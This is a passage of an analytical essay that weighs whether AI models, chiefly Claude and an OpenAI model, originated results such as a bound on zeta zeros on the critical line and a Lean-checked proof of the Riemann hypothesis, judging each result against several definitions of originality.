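The refutation is very unlikely to have been in the training data, because the many specialists who had worked on the problem would have heard of it. The tools had all been published. The MAA credited the model with its attitude rather than with new methods, and Aschieri saw no new concept in the proof. But nobody had combined the tools this way before, so the proof counts under the lenient version.

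OpenAI described the solution as autonomous, which would mean nobody supplied any of the mathematics. This is the company's own account, but there is no sign that anyone pointed the model towards number theory or told it that the conjecture was false.

Peers had tried and failed, which is much better evidence than the neglect of problem 728. Most of them believed the conjecture, so the model's contribution is clearest when measured against what they would have done rather than what they could have.

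The removal test doesn't fully apply in a case like this, because there were presumably no copies of the proof to remove. The system is therefore very unlikely to have recalled the whole solution, and nobody seems to have taken the decisive steps for this problem before.

### The zeros of the zeta function

For numbers s greater than 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to almost all complex numbers. The points where it equals zero determine how irregularly the primes are spread out. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested what is now called the Riemann hypothesis, that all the zeros that matter lie on one vertical line, the critical line. Any zeros off this line would come in mirror-image pairs across it.

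Without a proof of the hypothesis, mathematicians have tried to show that at least some of the zeros are on the line. Atle Selberg proved in 1942 that a positive share of them are, and Norman Levinson proved in 1974 that the share is at least a third. By 2020 the proven minimum was five twelfths, or about 41.7%. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude raised it to 67.2%.

Levinson's method had produced every record since 1974. Claude instead combined two other lines of work. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery assumed the Riemann hypothesis and used the primes to calculate how the zeros are spaced. Later mathematicians, including Siegfred Baluyot, Daniel Goldston, Ade Irma Suriajaya and Caroline Turnage-Butterbaugh, showed that the calculation with primes doesn't need the assumption. Separately, Enrico Bombieri studied a mathematical form built from the zeros, in which zeros off the line give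 negative directions.

A simplified version of the argument starts with N distinct zeros, s on the line and p pairs off it, so N = s + 2p. One can use these zeros to build a matrix, a square table of numbers, which has characteristic numbers called eigenvalues. Each zero on the line adds at most one positive eigenvalue, and so does each pair off the line, even though it contains two zeros. So the matrix has at most s + p positive eigenvalues.

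The primes reveal two facts about the eigenvalues without anyone having to know where the zeros are: they add up to about N, and their squares add up to about 4N/3. At least 3N/4 of them must then be positive. (The extreme case is 3N/4 eigenvalues of 4/3 each.) This gives

s + p ≥ 3N/4, and so s = 2(s + p) − N ≥ N/2

At least half of the zeros are on the line, which already beat the record. A sharper inequality also takes account of how much the two kinds of zeros contribute to the total, and gives

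s ≥ 4N − 2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3

A better choice of test functions then adds the last half a percentage point.

Nobody had asked Claude for any of this. Anthropic recounts that Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, told it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each worked on part of the job. Most of his messages were like "keep going" or "believe in yourself".

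*More Than Two Thirds of the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function* (Claude, 2026) describes the discovery in an appendix. One subagent tried to bound the number of negative directions in the form. The bound was vacuous, but the subagent found that counting the positive directions seemed to prove that half of the zeros are on the critical line. The model in charge judged this probably wrong and sent the argument to three reviewers, each assigned a different suspected flaw to check. After the argument passed review, Sumner asked whether the proportion could be raised, and a new subagent found the inequality that gives two thirds.

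That question probably mattered, since the work might otherwise have stopped at a half, but like the encouragement, it contained no mathematics. Sumner also didn't choose the problem that Claude solved. Under the no-hints test, this is at least as clear a case as problem 728, if the whole team of subagents counts as the solver. In the acknowledgments, Claude nevertheless calls Sumner the paper's human co-author "in every meaningful sense", while elsewhere the paper describes the mathematics as the model's own. Both statements can be true if authorship includes starting a piece of work and insisting that it continue, but then authorship is different from originating the solution.

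The published literature came close to the result. Goldston and Suriajaya had identified the exact step at which Montgomery's argument still needed the Riemann hypothesis, and had asked in print what would follow if that step could be done without it. Their papers contained the ingredients and described the gap between them, so a model trained on them could have learned from them where to look. Only Anthropic can check whether this model was. As far as anyone can tell, the literature did not contain the answer. Subagents downloaded 54 papers to look for an earlier version, and the manuscript was read by Goldston and by Brian Conrey, who had held the record from 1989.

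The same history affects the comparison with peers. Specialists had been in a position to take the last step for only about two years, because Baluyot and colleagues published their version of Montgomery's calculation in 2024. So the record's slow rise, from 40% to 41.6% in about thirty years, exaggerates how far the jump to 67.2% was beyond what specialists could do. The step needs fairly ordinary linear algebra. Still, some of the people best placed to take it were working on this obstacle and hadn't managed it, so Claude's contribution was considerable by this measure.

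The best candidate for a new component is the inequality behind the two thirds, which Claude derives from a known one by John von Neumann. Anthropic's summary instead emphasizes the "courage" to treat the zeros on and off the line together rather than separating them first. One judge would call the inequality new and another would call it a corollary, much as the judges of research ideas differed over what counts as invented, but nobody disputes that the combination of components is new.

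The evidence for the model's own reasoning is better here than in the other cases, because Anthropic published an annotated log of one subagent's work, recorded at the time. The log isn't a complete transcript, since Claude wrote the notes afterwards and short summaries replace most of the scripts and their output. It shows that the model first arrived at a half, through a failed attempt at something else, and then treated that result as suspect. A model with a stored proof of the two-thirds result is unlikely to have worked in that order.

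### The Riemann hypothesis

Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* pointed out in August that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution, and Anthropic didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to one. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who had checked the August result, released a proof he had found with Claude. It covers both the Riemann hypothesis and the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions.

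He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean. Volunteers compiled the code, compared its final statement with the standard one and ran several independently written proof checkers on it. They certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics. The proof is correct, but it is not yet known how it works or who contributed what.

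*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of Alpöge's own note. The new argument derives from one by Sergei Stepanov, who worked in a simpler setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. A version of the Riemann hypothesis was proved there in the 1940s. To limit how many points a curve can have, Stepanov constructed a function that equals zero many times over at each point. If a function has 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, and each point accounts for 10, there can't be more than 100 points. The repeats, which mathematicians call multiplicity, make the limit strong enough to be useful.

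One checks for repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so the new proof needed something extra. Alpöge writes that he had the two of them combine two different ideas from a toy setting, one of which was already new and shocking, and that he guided them to the right situation in which to apply those ideas. This led to *theta lifts*, which carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. A long chain of lifts was meant to serve in place of multiplicity.

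Claude then suggested a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over the powers of primes up to X, so a sum up to one million would take about a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He says there were tens of such moments, and that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

Claude did not originate this proof by the standard of no hints. Choosing the two ideas and finding the right place for them is high on the scale of help, somewhere between naming a technique and giving an outline. Part of the starting point also came from a rival company's AI, since Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October with a result related to Stepanov's method that OpenAI announced that day.

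If credit is assigned step by step, Claude gets credit for the length of the chain and presumably for many of the later steps. This relies on the memory of one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude and plainly admires Claude. But he is also crediting Claude with work he could have claimed himself, which makes his account more believable on this point.

Outsiders find it hard to say how much the steering mattered. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Quanta Magazine contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which took a single prompt. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage writes that Alpöge has been perhaps better than anyone else at getting new theorems out of AI. He doesn't know how much of this is due to skill rather than access to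 better models and more computing, and guesses "surely some of both". Giving other number theorists the same model and budget could show how much is skill.

The whole proof was not in the training data. People had been looking for one since 1859, and a published proof would have been famous. Claude did have help reaching it, so the result meets the definition "it wasn't in the training data" but not "nobody helped", the two definitions that people most often confuse.

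It's much harder to say which of the ideas are new. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A Lean proof doesn't mark which steps somebody published decades ago. The code's only direct dependency is Mathlib, so it also has to include proofs of any other published theorems it needs. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Much of the 17 million lines may therefore be existing mathematics rewritten in Lean. The written versions Alpöge had tried ran to more than 250,000 pages.

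People have started to extract the argument from the Lean code. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates and a main inequality about a sum over powers of primes. The guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses without proving them, so readers still have to consult the Lean code for those. It also lists the published results that the code uses, so readers can see what the proof adds to them.

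Even a perfect list of the new ideas wouldn't show which were Claude's. Alpöge describes the Fourier-analytic ideas in the toy setting as simple and new, but he brought them to the later work. To attribute the rest, someone would have to go through the conversations and mark who first proposed each step. For now, it is unclear whether Claude meets the strict version of the new-idea definition, although it seems unlikely that anyone could prove the Riemann hypothesis without a new component.

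In the comparison with peers, a peer is supposed to have the same knowledge and the same hints. The failure of mathematicians over 167 years shows how hard the whole problem was, but not how hard it was for someone who already had Alpöge's two ideas and the right setting. Alpöge is the only person known to have been in that position, and by his own account Claude got further than he did. He is only one peer, and he was working with Claude rather than against it, but he is an expert on the subject and had every reason to want to solve the problem first.

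The model's own reasoning again produced part of the proof. Claude can't have recalled the length of a chain that nobody had thought of building, unless somebody had built a similar one for another purpose. The plan that made the chain worth considering was at least partly Alpöge's.

### Where the verdicts agree and where they split

The unit distance counterexample and the zeta-zeros result count as the models' own work under nearly every definition. Anyone who allows a model to use what it has learned, and accepts a new combination of known ideas as a contribution, can say that models originated both. Those who disagree either think that no model could originate anything or require a new component, and they wouldn't change their minds even if the companies published all their records.

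An AI system solved problem 728 in January with little help, but a specialist could probably have solved it too. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, after everyone else had failed, but with a great deal of expert help. People who have the facts right can still rank these results differently because they mean different things by "itself". Someone who asks about hints will rank problem 728 higher, while someone who asks what peers could have done will rank the Riemann hypothesis higher.

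More information would settle other disagreements. With a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the logs behind it, people could tell which new ideas were Claude's. OpenAI's full records could confirm that nobody steered the model towards the unit distance counterexample. Access to the training data would help most with problem 728, where an unknown earlier solution is a real possibility, and least with the Riemann hypothesis, since nobody doubts that the data lacked a complete proof.

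| Did the AI originate it? | Problem 728 | Unit distances | Zeta zeros | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None is possible | No | No | No | No |
| Absence from the training data | Probably, unless an adaptable method counts as a match | Almost certainly | Very probably | Almost certainly, for the whole proof |
| No help | Yes, unless asking for a different approach counts | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Yes, since the input was encouragement | No, though some steps were Claude's |
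| A new idea, if new combinations count | Yes | Yes | Yes | Jointly with Alpöge |
| A new idea, if a new component is needed | No | Probably not | Disputed | Not yet known |
| Peers with the same knowledge | Only slightly | To a large extent | To a large extent | To a large extent for the late steps, by Alpöge's account |
| The model's own reasoning | Probably | Very probably | Very probably | In part |
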